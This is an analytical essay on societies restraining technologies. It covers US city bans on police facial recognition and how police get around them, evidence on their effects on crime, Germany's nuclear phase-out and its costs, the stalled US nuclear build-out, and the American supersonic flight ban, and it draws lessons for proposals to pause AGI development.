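Face-matching software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for another photograph. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored image to confirm someone's identity, as when a person unlocks a phone. In a one-to-many search, police have an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software compares it with a whole database, such as driving-licence photos. It returns a list of the strongest matches and the names attached to them, as Taliaferro (2025) explains in *Facing the Facts*, an economics thesis on the bans. Live identification runs this kind of search continuously on everyone who walks past a camera.

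The number of mistakes grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A phone check is very safe because it makes only one comparison. But a search through 2.5 million photos will match 2.5 strangers on average, even if the person police want is not in the database. If cameras compare 50,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, they make 50 million comparisons and raise about 50 false alarms.

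Error rates in real use depend heavily on the image. *Scan City* (2021) reports that the software works best with good lighting, high resolution, and an uncovered face turned to the camera. Police rarely have such an image. In tests by NIST, the US government's standards agency, the error rate is about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Accuracy is much lower when police try to identify people from surveillance images.

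### The civil-liberties case

Wrongful arrest is the most concrete harm. In 2020, Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him as a thief. The city later paid him $300,000 and agreed to change how its police use the technology.

Facial recognition also makes more errors for some groups than for others. The figures that campaigners quote most often come from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested software that classifies faces as male or female. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Taliaferro, like many writers, treats these as rates of misidentification, but the software did not match faces, so the figures don't measure how often police searches go wrong. Federal tests are more relevant, and a speaker at a public hearing in Milwaukee in February 2026 cited some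 that found false matches as much as 10 to 100 times more common for Black people. Holmes (2026) reports the hearing at length in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*.

Other objections concern what police could do with software that worked perfectly. They could follow a person's movements across a city, or photograph a demonstration and learn who attended. People who know this may stay away from demonstrations. Police in Long Beach, California, reportedly ran more than 4,000 facial recognition searches between 2009 and 2020. The trade news site Biometric Update reports in *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* that, according to the records, most of these searches involved people at lawful protests against police brutality, and that the records included no criminal case numbers.

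Better accuracy would answer the complaint about unequal errors if it improved for every group. It would also prevent many wrongful arrests, though not those that come from careless use. New York police, for example, have searched with a photograph of a celebrity who looked like their suspect. But better accuracy would worsen tracking and the chilling of protest, because more accurate software makes people easier for a government to follow. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, told Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance".

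Whether someone should want a pause or a ban depends on which of these objections they hold. A residents' group called Stop Crime SF agreed that San Francisco should not use the technology in 2019, but preferred a moratorium to a ban. Its *Statement on San Francisco's Ban of Facial Recognition Technology* argued that the software would improve and could then help to find missing children and people with dementia. That position is sensible for anyone who worries only about errors, but Hofer had no reason to want a ban that ended once the software became accurate.

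Secrecy is a separate complaint, and disclosure rules could address much of it without a ban. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined 16 cases that Milwaukee police had presented as successes for facial recognition. In a handful of them, the police reports never mentioned the technology. Defence lawyers told the ACLU that prosecutors had sometimes failed to disclose its use, and that when they asked how the software worked, they learned that this was a trade secret.

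### San Francisco's ordinance

San Francisco was the first American city to pass a ban. Its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, approved the ordinance by eight votes to one in May 2019. The ordinance applies to all 53 city departments, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use of public facial biometrics*.

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance was mainly about surveillance in general. It grew out of a 2014 case in which an automated number-plate reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's car as stolen. Six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. Under the ordinance, departments need the supervisors' approval before they acquire most surveillance tools, and must publish reports on how they use them. The ordinance banned only facial recognition outright. The supervisors found that its danger to civil rights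 and liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Administrative Code*, 2019).

They made it unlawful for a department to obtain, keep, access or use the technology, or any information that came from it. There are several limits:

- The District Attorney and the Sheriff can escape the rules when they investigate or prosecute. They have to certify in writing that they need a particular tool and either explain how the rules would obstruct them or declare that even explaining would do so.
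- The ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. News reports often described this as an exemption for the whole airport and port.
- A department that receives a match it did not ask for breaks no rule, as long as it records the fact in its annual report.
- Companies and private individuals can use facial recognition as they like, and can share what they find with police during an investigation.

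The city has since amended the ban. Because many ordinary devices have built-in face matching, a department may now own one if it cannot delete the feature and does not use it. The current code, which the City and County of San Francisco (2019) publishes with its amendments, also applies the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this may not cover a search that another police force runs on its own computers. But that reading would leave little purpose for the exception for matches that nobody requested, so it seems more likely that the supervisors still meant to forbid requested searches.

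In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the city's surveillance ordinance by letting police use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy for approval. The ordinance's ban on facial recognition, its strictest part, overrides this permission.

San Francisco gave up less with its 2019 ban than the headlines implied. The city's police had already stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, according to KQED, the local public broadcaster.

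### Laws that reached further

In February 2021, Minneapolis barred its agencies from buying facial recognition technology. Its police had been using a system that belonged to the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office, which they had accessed 237 times in five years, so the city also barred agencies from using the technology through a partner agency or asking a partner to run a search for them. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* also reports that the police chief, Medaria Arradondo, objected that nobody had consulted him. The ACLU replied that it had raised the subject in quarterly meetings with him. Private businesses remained free to use the technology.

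Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by restricting private entities as well as its own agencies. *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities* bans such use in places of public accommodation, which are places such as shops, hotels and restaurants that serve the public. A supermarket in Portland therefore cannot scan its customers' faces to look for known shoplifters. A company in Portland can still write such software and sell it to a supermarket elsewhere.

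### How the bans fared

US cities adopted bans quickly at first and then almost stopped. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. The 2023 figure is slightly wrong, because the assembly of Anchorage, Alaska, voted 10–1 that April for a near-total ban on use by city agencies. *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*, also from Biometric Update, notes an exception for investigations that involve several agencies.

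Several governments also dropped their restrictions or let them expire. In July 2022, Virginia dropped a year-old rule that barred local police from using facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature. California's three-year moratorium on using it with police body cameras expired in January 2023, and a legislator who had co-sponsored the moratorium then proposed a bill to permit some uses.

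In the clearest reversal, the New Orleans council overturned the city's December 2020 ban in July 2022. Carrier Management (2022), an insurance trade magazine, attributed the retreat there and elsewhere to rising crime and to lobbying by the software's developers. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent said he needed the technology to solve the crimes. The ban had been in force for only part of that period, and murder rose across the United States at the time, including in cities with no ban, so the ban probably did not cause much of the increase. But a council facing such an increase finds it hard to refuse police a tool they ask for.

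Between October 2022 and July 2023, New Orleans police used facial recognition 13 times. It suggested an identity in five cases, two of which the police judged to be bad matches, and it led to no arrests. Officers made 15 requests, 14 to identify Black men and one to identify a Black woman. Thirteen searches are too few to show that the technology is useless, but the results fell well short of what its supporters had promised.

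Public opinion helps explain why the bans stalled. In a 2022 national survey, 46% of American adults thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea and 27% thought it was a bad one. Bans passed where local opinion differed from national opinion, or where organised groups cared more about the issue than everyone else did.

State legislatures have mostly set conditions on facial recognition instead of banning it. A dozen states limited police use in 2022, and 15 did at the end of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police searches, while Maryland allows searches only for serious crimes. ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) reports that nearly two dozen states had enacted or expanded restrictions by August 2025, but that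 count includes laws on commercial use, which explains part of the increase.

Counts of the bans also vary. A May 2022 tally listed 17 partial or total bans by cities and counties, fewer than the earlier figures' total of 23. Tallies differ in how they treat partial bans, county bans and repeals. A later industry count, in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*, gives 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont.

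There have been new restrictions in 2026. In Milwaukee, police admitted at the February hearing that they were still asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them while they drafted a policy. More than 60 residents came, and testimony lasted over three hours. The city's Fire and Police Commission had lost its power to make police policy in 2023 but could still issue directives to the chief, and several commissioners openly discussed doing so. The next day the department announced that it would stop requesting the searches.

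*Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) describes a moratorium that the police chief ordered until the department finishes its policy. The article quotes the chief's office as saying that it still believes the technology is useful but considers public trust "far more valuable". Because the moratorium is not a law, the chief could presumably end it as easily as he began it.

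In October 2026, Pflugerville, Texas, prohibited facial recognition unless the city council authorises it, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*. The same month, Tempe, Arizona, banned most police use of number-plate readers. ABC15's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban police use of automated license plate readers* describes a clause that lets Tempe police receive another agency's data for a specific investigation if they did not request or direct the search. This condition, similar to one San Francisco wrote seven years earlier, is meant to stop police from using other agencies to get around the ban.

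### Evasion and the limits of a city's power

Police can get around a local ban by asking a neighbouring force to run the search for them. The Washington Post found that San Francisco police had done this at least five times since 2019, through Daly City police and a regional intelligence centre. None of those searches produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, have made at least 13 such requests since 2020, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

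Some police believe that local bans on facial recognition still let them use results from elsewhere. When the news organisation The Markup asked about 17 bans for *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021), officials in six cities said that police could still get such results. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said her department could use information from both outside agencies and businesses, but an ACLU lawyer said the city's law contained no such exception. Police in Easthampton, in the same state, believed they could accept results from other agencies but not from businesses.

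EFF, a digital-rights group, therefore advises cities to ban the use of facial recognition results as well as the software. Even that may not be enough, since police often cannot tell how another agency arrived at a tip. Officers might ignore a rule strict enough to exclude every doubtful tip.

The documented evasion in San Francisco amounts to five searches in about five years, far fewer than the 237 that police in Minneapolis, a smaller city, ran before their ban. If the records are complete, the ban prevented most of the searches that San Francisco's police would otherwise have made. But the records may well be incomplete. Former district attorney Chesa Boudin said that police were "using it but not saying they are using it". When Boston passed its ban, the city claimed that its police had never used the technology, but the ACLU obtained documents showing that detectives had used it many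 times.

City bans also don't bind federal agencies. During an immigration crackdown in Minnesota in the winter of 2025–26, videos showed federal agents photographing protesters and using facial recognition on people they had detained. Biometric Update has reported that immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people suspected of immigration violations and, increasingly, protesters. Five years earlier, Minneapolis had barred its own police from using facial recognition, but the ban didn't cover federal agents, whom many residents feared more. Several speakers in Milwaukee doubted that their city could keep federal agencies away from any data its police collected.

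The European Union's AI Act binds national police forces, and its limits on facial recognition cover far more people than all the American city ordinances together. Since February 2025, it has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. To use an exception, police need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, advance approval from a court or independent authority. The Act does not ban searches of recorded footage, so police can still identify people from the previous day's recording of a demonstration, subject to other rules.

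### The police case and the effects on crime

Police say facial recognition gives them leads in violent crimes they would otherwise fail to solve. Milwaukee's police union argued that the software does not replace ordinary detective work and that officers cannot arrest anyone on a match alone. On this view, a ban makes suspects safer but puts residents and officers at greater risk. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the bans, adds that automation could let a city hire fewer police. Its *Banning Facial Recognition Will Not Advance Efforts at Police Reform* (2020) proposes standards and oversight instead of bans.

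The legal scholar Bambauer argues in *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option* that bans make it harder to shorten sentences and decriminalise minor offences, reforms that many opponents of facial recognition also want. A society can discourage crime by catching more offenders or by punishing those it catches more harshly, so if it refuses tools that help catch offenders, it must accept harsher punishment or more crime. The argument works only if the technology does help police catch the guilty. It also treats surveillance as a harm to be weighed against other harms, which someone who fears that protesters will be identified may not accept.

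Taliaferro tested whether bans increase crime. He compared eight Massachusetts cities that passed bans between 2019 and 2021 with the other cities in a sample of 293, using police reports from 2017 to 2023. If crime in the eight cities rose relative to the others after the bans, the bans might be the cause. These are his estimates, in monthly crimes per 100,000 people:

| Crime | Average before the ban | Estimated effect of the ban | 95% confidence interval |
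|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 10.1 | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.2 |
| Burglary | 4.8 | −1.9 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Vehicle theft | 2.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 to +0.5 |
| Robbery | 2.6 | 0.0 | −1.1 to +1.0 |
| Aggravated assault | 6.7 | −1.1 | −5.1 to +3.0 |
| Simple assault | 15.0 | 0.0 | −5.2 to +5.2 |

Only the rise in vandalism was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Taliaferro tested eleven types of crime, so chance alone would produce about one such result. He reasonably concludes that police have no good evidence that the technology reduces crime, but the study is also too small to show that the bans did no harm. The interval for robbery, for example, runs from a 40% fall to a 40% rise. And if police in these cities seldom used the software before the bans, or borrowed it afterwards, the bans changed too little for the crime figures to be very informative.

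Taliaferro also compared crime shortly before and after bans in cities across the country. In the 30 days after a ban, robberies rose by about 0.09 a day per 100,000 people, from an average of 0.32, an increase that was significant at the 1% level. This supports the police case, but he is right to advise caution, because the method has no comparison cities, many of the bans came during the pandemic and the protests of 2020, and vandalism fell over the same 30 days.

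A ban's effect on solving crimes should be easier to detect than its effect on crime itself, because police use the software mostly to find suspects. Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, studied clearance rates, the share of crimes that police count as solved. They found that full bans reduced clearance rates significantly and by similar amounts across races and genders. They think this challenges the assumption that the technology is biased. The study is decent evidence that the bans hindered police, but weaker evidence about bias, since police can clear a case by arresting the wrong person.

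Studies of cities that adopted the technology have had mixed results. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in those that adopted it at different times. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and serious violence, without greater racial disparity in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted early had the largest reductions, and the study's interpretation is that the benefits grow with time. But the software of the early 2000s was far less accurate than today's, so the larger reductions could instead reflect other differences between early adopters and the rest.

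Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) had earlier found a less favourable result on race. Across 1,136 cities in 2016, police use of facial recognition was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. Comparing cities within one year makes it harder to separate the technology's effect from other differences between them. But one study measured arrests for violence and the other measured arrests more broadly, so they could both be right.

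The bans probably leave some crimes unsolved, though nobody has measured this well. A voter could accept that and still support a ban because of concerns about tracking and protest, just as voters accept that requiring warrants lets some offenders escape.

### Banning use and banning development

The bans show that people can refuse a technology without opposing growth. San Francisco is one of the richest centres of the software industry, and its ordinance met little local opposition. The city's supervisors wrote about civil rights and racial injustice and did not propose that anyone produce or consume less. Critics nevertheless accused them of opposing progress. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology", like Cuba. *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), from the New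 Jersey State Policy Lab, argues that people should see such limits as part of democratic oversight, not "as resistance to progress".

The bans in Minneapolis and Milwaukee are better evidence than San Francisco's that governments will refuse a technology they find useful. Police in Minneapolis and Milwaukee were using facial recognition and wanted to continue, while San Francisco's police had stopped testing it before the ban.

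The bans did not stop anyone from developing facial recognition. The United States has roughly 18,000 law-enforcement agencies, so when twenty-odd cities refuse to buy the software, its makers lose very few customers. They can still sell it to other police forces, the federal government, airports, shops and phone makers, and use the income to improve it. Its accuracy improved greatly as the bans spread. Even if every city had fully enforced its ban, the technology would have developed in almost the same way.

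Closing a much larger market might slow development, but the remaining customers could still pay for it. To stop development directly, a government would have to forbid companies to train face-matching software, wherever they meant to sell it. It would then have to decide what to do about phones that unlock by matching their owner's face, and about general image-recognition research that makes face matching easier. Joy's worry about telling forbidden work from legitimate work would fully apply. The cities avoided this problem because they restricted only what their own employees could do.

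The EU's AI Act comes a little closer to restricting development. It forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built its database from images on the internet. Developers can still make face-matching software with images they obtain by other means.

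A city that bans police use of facial recognition can protect its residents even if other cities keep using it. The harm is roughly proportional to how much police use the technology, so a city that stops most searches protects most of the people it set out to protect. But a city or country that bans only the use of AGI gets no protection if a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. Even a worldwide ban on use would come too late if the danger begins when developers build or test the system.

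Each new government can also reconsider a ban on using a technology that already exists. New Orleans reversed its ban within two years, and its police could start searching again almost at once because companies still had the software for sale. If nobody had built the software, the council would have had to wait years for it, and homicides might have fallen again in the meantime. A ban on development would therefore probably take longer to undo, although it is harder to impose.

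Evasions of these bans are also a poor guide to AGI. An officer can evade a ban on searches by emailing a willing colleague, and the search may not be recorded in the case file. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, takes a large data centre and months of work. Anyone doing this secretly would have to hide far more than the officer does, but could also gain far more.

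## Nuclear power and supersonic flight

City bans on facial recognition barely affected the firms that make it. Nuclear power in the United States and supersonic passenger flight suffered much larger setbacks. In the 1960s many engineers and governments expected both to become common, but both then stalled for decades while the economy kept growing.

### The gap in American reactors

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 AI Impacts essay by Jeffrey Heninger, opens with a thought experiment. Suppose someone in 1978 had learned that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission had projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, and even that was lower than its earlier projections. Someone who believed the projection might well have concluded that a catastrophe was coming, such as a nuclear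 war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. According to Heninger, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomic, and the rest of society carried on.

Taken literally, the claim about 2023 is false, and Heninger admits in a footnote that it is "not quite fair". He measures from the start of construction at Shearon Harris in North Carolina to the end of construction at Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In between, utilities finished dozens of reactors they had already begun. The last of these, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, took from 1973 to 2016. American reactors produced nearly three times as much electricity in 2023 as in 1978, and their share of the total rose from about an eighth to about a fifth. But utilities began almost no new plants for about 35 years, until work on Vogtle 3 started in 2013.

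The thought experiment still holds after this correction. Between 1978 and 2023 the American economy roughly tripled after inflation, and output per person about doubled. Growth was slower than in the 1950s and 1960s, and Heninger thinks cheaper nuclear electricity would have raised it somewhat. But Americans burned coal and gas to generate the electricity that nuclear plants would have supplied, so the stall deprived them only of the advantages nuclear power would have had over those fuels.

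### Why utilities stopped building

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979, is the best-known explanation for the stall but probably the weakest, because new orders had almost stopped before it happened. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident brought new rules and more public opposition, which surely made the stall longer.

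Weak demand explains the timing better. Until the early 1970s, Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered plants to match. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, so they cancelled reactors and some coal plants. But demand kept growing, and in later decades utilities met it mostly with coal and gas. Explaining that choice requires explaining why reactors cost so much.

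Heninger blames regulation, which he describes as a ratchet because rules got stricter and did not loosen again. Part of the damage came from changing the rules while plants were half built. Contractors had to redo finished work, and every month of delay added interest on money the utility had already borrowed, when interest rates were very high. Regulatory and financial costs made each other worse, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

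Experience in other countries shows that reactors could be affordable. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) cites research on Sweden, which expanded nuclear power quickly between 1960 and 1990 and cut carbon emissions by more than 75% in less than two decades, with stable electricity prices. France achieved something similar, but the French state planned a long series of similar reactors while American utilities each commissioned their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. Vogtle is evidence that regulation wasn't the only problem. Its builders had their licence before they began the main construction, yet the two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late.

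Some US states decided to stop building nuclear plants. Since 1976, California has forbidden new reactors until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste permanently. But no federal law ever banned nuclear power, and most of the stall came from utilities separately canceling plants they no longer expected to be profitable. The stall is therefore good evidence that one large industry can stop growing while the economy grows, but weak evidence that a government can cause this on purpose. If regulation was the main cause, the case is still encouraging for people who want to slow AI, because safety rules halted new construction without anyone having to win a vote for a ban. The case is less relevant to AI if the main cause was weak demand, since companies are eager to buy AI.

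### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany did decide to give up nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took power in 1998 banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and an estimated 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. Merkel returned to a version of the original plan. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed immediately, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

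The decision followed an accident abroad and pressure at home, not a change in what German reactors cost to run, so economists can use it to estimate what restraint costs. But much else changed in those years, including fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power. To isolate the effect of the closures, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from 2010 to 2017. The model predicts each power plant's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and similar data. They ran it with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

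| | Average yearly effect of the phase-out |
|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | −53.2 TWh (−38%) |
| Electricity from hard coal | +28.5 TWh (+32%) |
| Electricity from gas | +8.3 TWh (+26%) |
| Net imports of electricity | +10.2 TWh (+37%) |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +36.3 million tonnes (+13%) |
| Deaths from air pollution | over 1,100 |

Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion is the value they assign to the lives lost. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only 3.9%. The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident and the cost of storing waste, but even the largest estimates of these benefits are far below $12 billion.

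The number of deaths is less certain than the change in fuels. The estimate of 1,100 deaths is based on the emissions that power plants reported. When the same economists instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, and counted only people living within 20 kilometres, they put the damage from early deaths at $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the value they place on a life. The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, which is lower than the working paper's but still much larger than the benefits.

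Two later studies compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries chosen so that its emissions match Germany's before 2011. If their emissions diverge afterwards, the phase-out is the likely cause. Renuart and Li (2024), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, found that German emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by 7% between 2010 and 2015, while those of the synthetic Germany fell by 14%. They found a similar gap for carbon dioxide, using data that end in 2019. Loiacono and colleagues followed carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas for longer. They also found that the phase-out slowed the fall in emissions, but the gap began to close in 2017 and was gone by 2023, which they attribute to the rapid growth of German wind and solar power.

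This is a real disagreement about how long the damage lasted, but the phase-out did harm either way. By the time Germany's emissions matched the comparison countries' in 2023, the phase-out had caused twelve years of extra emissions, and people had died as a result. Germany also burned less gas in 2022 and 2023 because Russia cut off supplies, which was unrelated to the reactors. Emissions would have fallen further if Germany had built the same wind farms and kept its reactors running.

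Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany would not have built the same wind farms if it had kept nuclear power. Conrad Kunze and Paul Lehmann, in RenewEconomy's *The myth of the dark side of Germany’s Energiewende*, argue that emissions would have been higher if the country had kept nuclear power and not turned to renewables. The two policies shared some supporters. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues equate this increase to about 30 TWh a year by 2017. Even if the phase-out caused all of it, that makes up for little more than half of the nuclear electricity lost. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says that coal and imports remain the main replacements after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

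Campaigners give much higher figures. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) claims 950 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026 and 24,000 early deaths. The carbon dioxide figure averages about 63 million tonnes a year over fifteen years, compared with 36 million in the working paper. The closure of more reactors after 2017 justifies some of the difference, but the later growth of renewables would make it smaller.

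The phase-out was still popular, with 81% of Germans supporting it in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people remember a nuclear accident and fear another, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The reactors' owners also had a reason to limit their opposition, because they owned coal plants too, and the phase-out raised operating profits at hard-coal plants by 64%.

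Many governments have since turned back towards nuclear power. South Korea had put its phase-out on hold by 2022, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. It is too early to say whether the country will meet that goal, but it fell short of the projection made in 1973. Some of the new demand for nuclear power comes from AI. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart.

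### The supersonic ban

A plane flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes, so the air in front of it cannot move aside before it arrives. The plane compresses that air abruptly and creates shock waves. On their way to the ground these merge into two sudden changes in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people below hear as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The plane creates shock waves for as long as it flies faster than sound, not only when it passes that speed. They trail behind it in a cone that sweeps over everyone near its path, in a strip that an opponent estimated in 1970 at 40 to 60 miles wide.

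In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people would get used to sonic booms. For six months, planes subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, starting at seven in the morning. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the FAA received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage. At the end, 73% of residents surveyed said they could live with the booms indefinitely, which the agency treated as a success. But residents had become less tolerant during the test, as that figure had started at 91% and the share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%.

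While Britain and France were developing Concorde together, the United States was funding a larger and faster airliner. William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded a league in 1967 to stop it. His answer to anyone who accused him of opposing progress was, "We all believe in progress, but some things just aren't progress." Environmental groups joined him, as did economists who doubted that the plane would ever pay for itself. Some scientists warned that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer. Congress ended the funding in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

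The two decisions affected different stages. Congress stopped the development of an American supersonic airliner by withdrawing funding, and no company continued at its own expense. The FAA restricted only civil use, so the air force kept its supersonic planes. The ban also hurt foreign competitors. It confined Concorde mostly to routes over the ocean. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at first, ever operated it regularly.

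The United States had thus dropped out of a race with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, but it lost little, because supersonic travel turned out to be a small and expensive service. For the same reason, the ban only partly explains why supersonic travel stalled. American law did not prevent airlines from flying supersonic planes across the Atlantic, yet nobody replaced Concorde when it retired.

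The 1973 rule limited speed, although the FAA's concern was noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and that airlines had no dependable way to control it. The agency had said that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and at modest supersonic speeds they now can. Sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down, so in the right conditions the shock waves bend upwards before they reach the surface.

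On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban. The deadline was 180 days, or early December 2025, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal rules. The FAA did not publish even a proposal until 2 July 2026, with comments due by 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Under the proposal, operators could fly at any speed as long as the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. They would have to show the FAA once that they could meet this limit, and would then need no permission for individual flights. Congress has also been considering a bill on supersonic flight. In late 2026 the repeal still appears to have been only a proposal, so the ban remained in force.

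If the FAA adopts the proposal, it will replace the ban on supersonic speed with a limit on the harm that led to the ban. That is a reasonable way to end a ban if the new limit is right. Popular Science objects that nobody has yet tested how communities respond to the new, quieter planes.

### Whether a world without AGI would stagnate

Heninger wrote about reactors because people arguing about AI kept claiming that a lasting stop would end in disaster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that humanity either makes AGI go well or waits "for the asteroid to hit". The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but the chance that people without AI would be dead or heading for social collapse within a century at more than 50%. Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state.

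Heninger thinks all three resemble the person in 1978. They think AI is so important that only something equally dramatic could stop it or follow from stopping it. He expects a duller future, in which rules stifle one field while progress continues in others, such as fusion and space travel. On the possibility of the work moving abroad, he argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters are difficult to rebuild elsewhere. Other countries find it much easier to copy a technology than to invent one. He notes that even China's newest types of reactor derive from American and German experiments of the 1960s.

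That last point is weaker than it looks, because petrol engines are also a nineteenth-century design and have improved enormously. But his main point is correct that nobody needed a world government to keep the number of reactors down. This was because a country that built extra reactors did not threaten anyone else by doing so, and a country that built none could burn coal. A government that expects great power from AGI has much more reason to cheat.

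Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that people can copy a finished system at almost no cost. He replies that training the leading models takes a great deal of expensive hardware, which only a few companies can make. Better algorithms could reduce the amount needed, but he expects them to improve much more slowly once a long pause drives money and talent elsewhere. He adds that most of his precedents lasted about fifty years, so they are relevant to a pause of a century but hardly to one of a thousand years. Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for fifty years.

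### Whether societies restrain the wrong technologies

Germany's experience supports a different objection, which is that people can stop a technology but often stop the wrong one. Nuclear power causes about 12 grams of greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour, compared with 490 for gas and 820 for coal. By the higher of the two estimates of deaths, about twenty people died for every terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity that Germany gave up. A group of experts convened by United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Germany's nuclear phase-out, which was meant to prevent another such disaster, may have killed as many people within four years.

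Opponents of nuclear power warned of an invisible danger, irreversible accidents, and companies that played down the risks. Opponents of AGI make similar arguments. If these arguments led Germany, a rich and well-informed country, to choose coal, a critic can reasonably ask why anyone should trust them now. The critic might add that restraint has uncounted victims, such as the people killed by German coal smoke or, in the case of AI, people who would die of diseases it could have cured.

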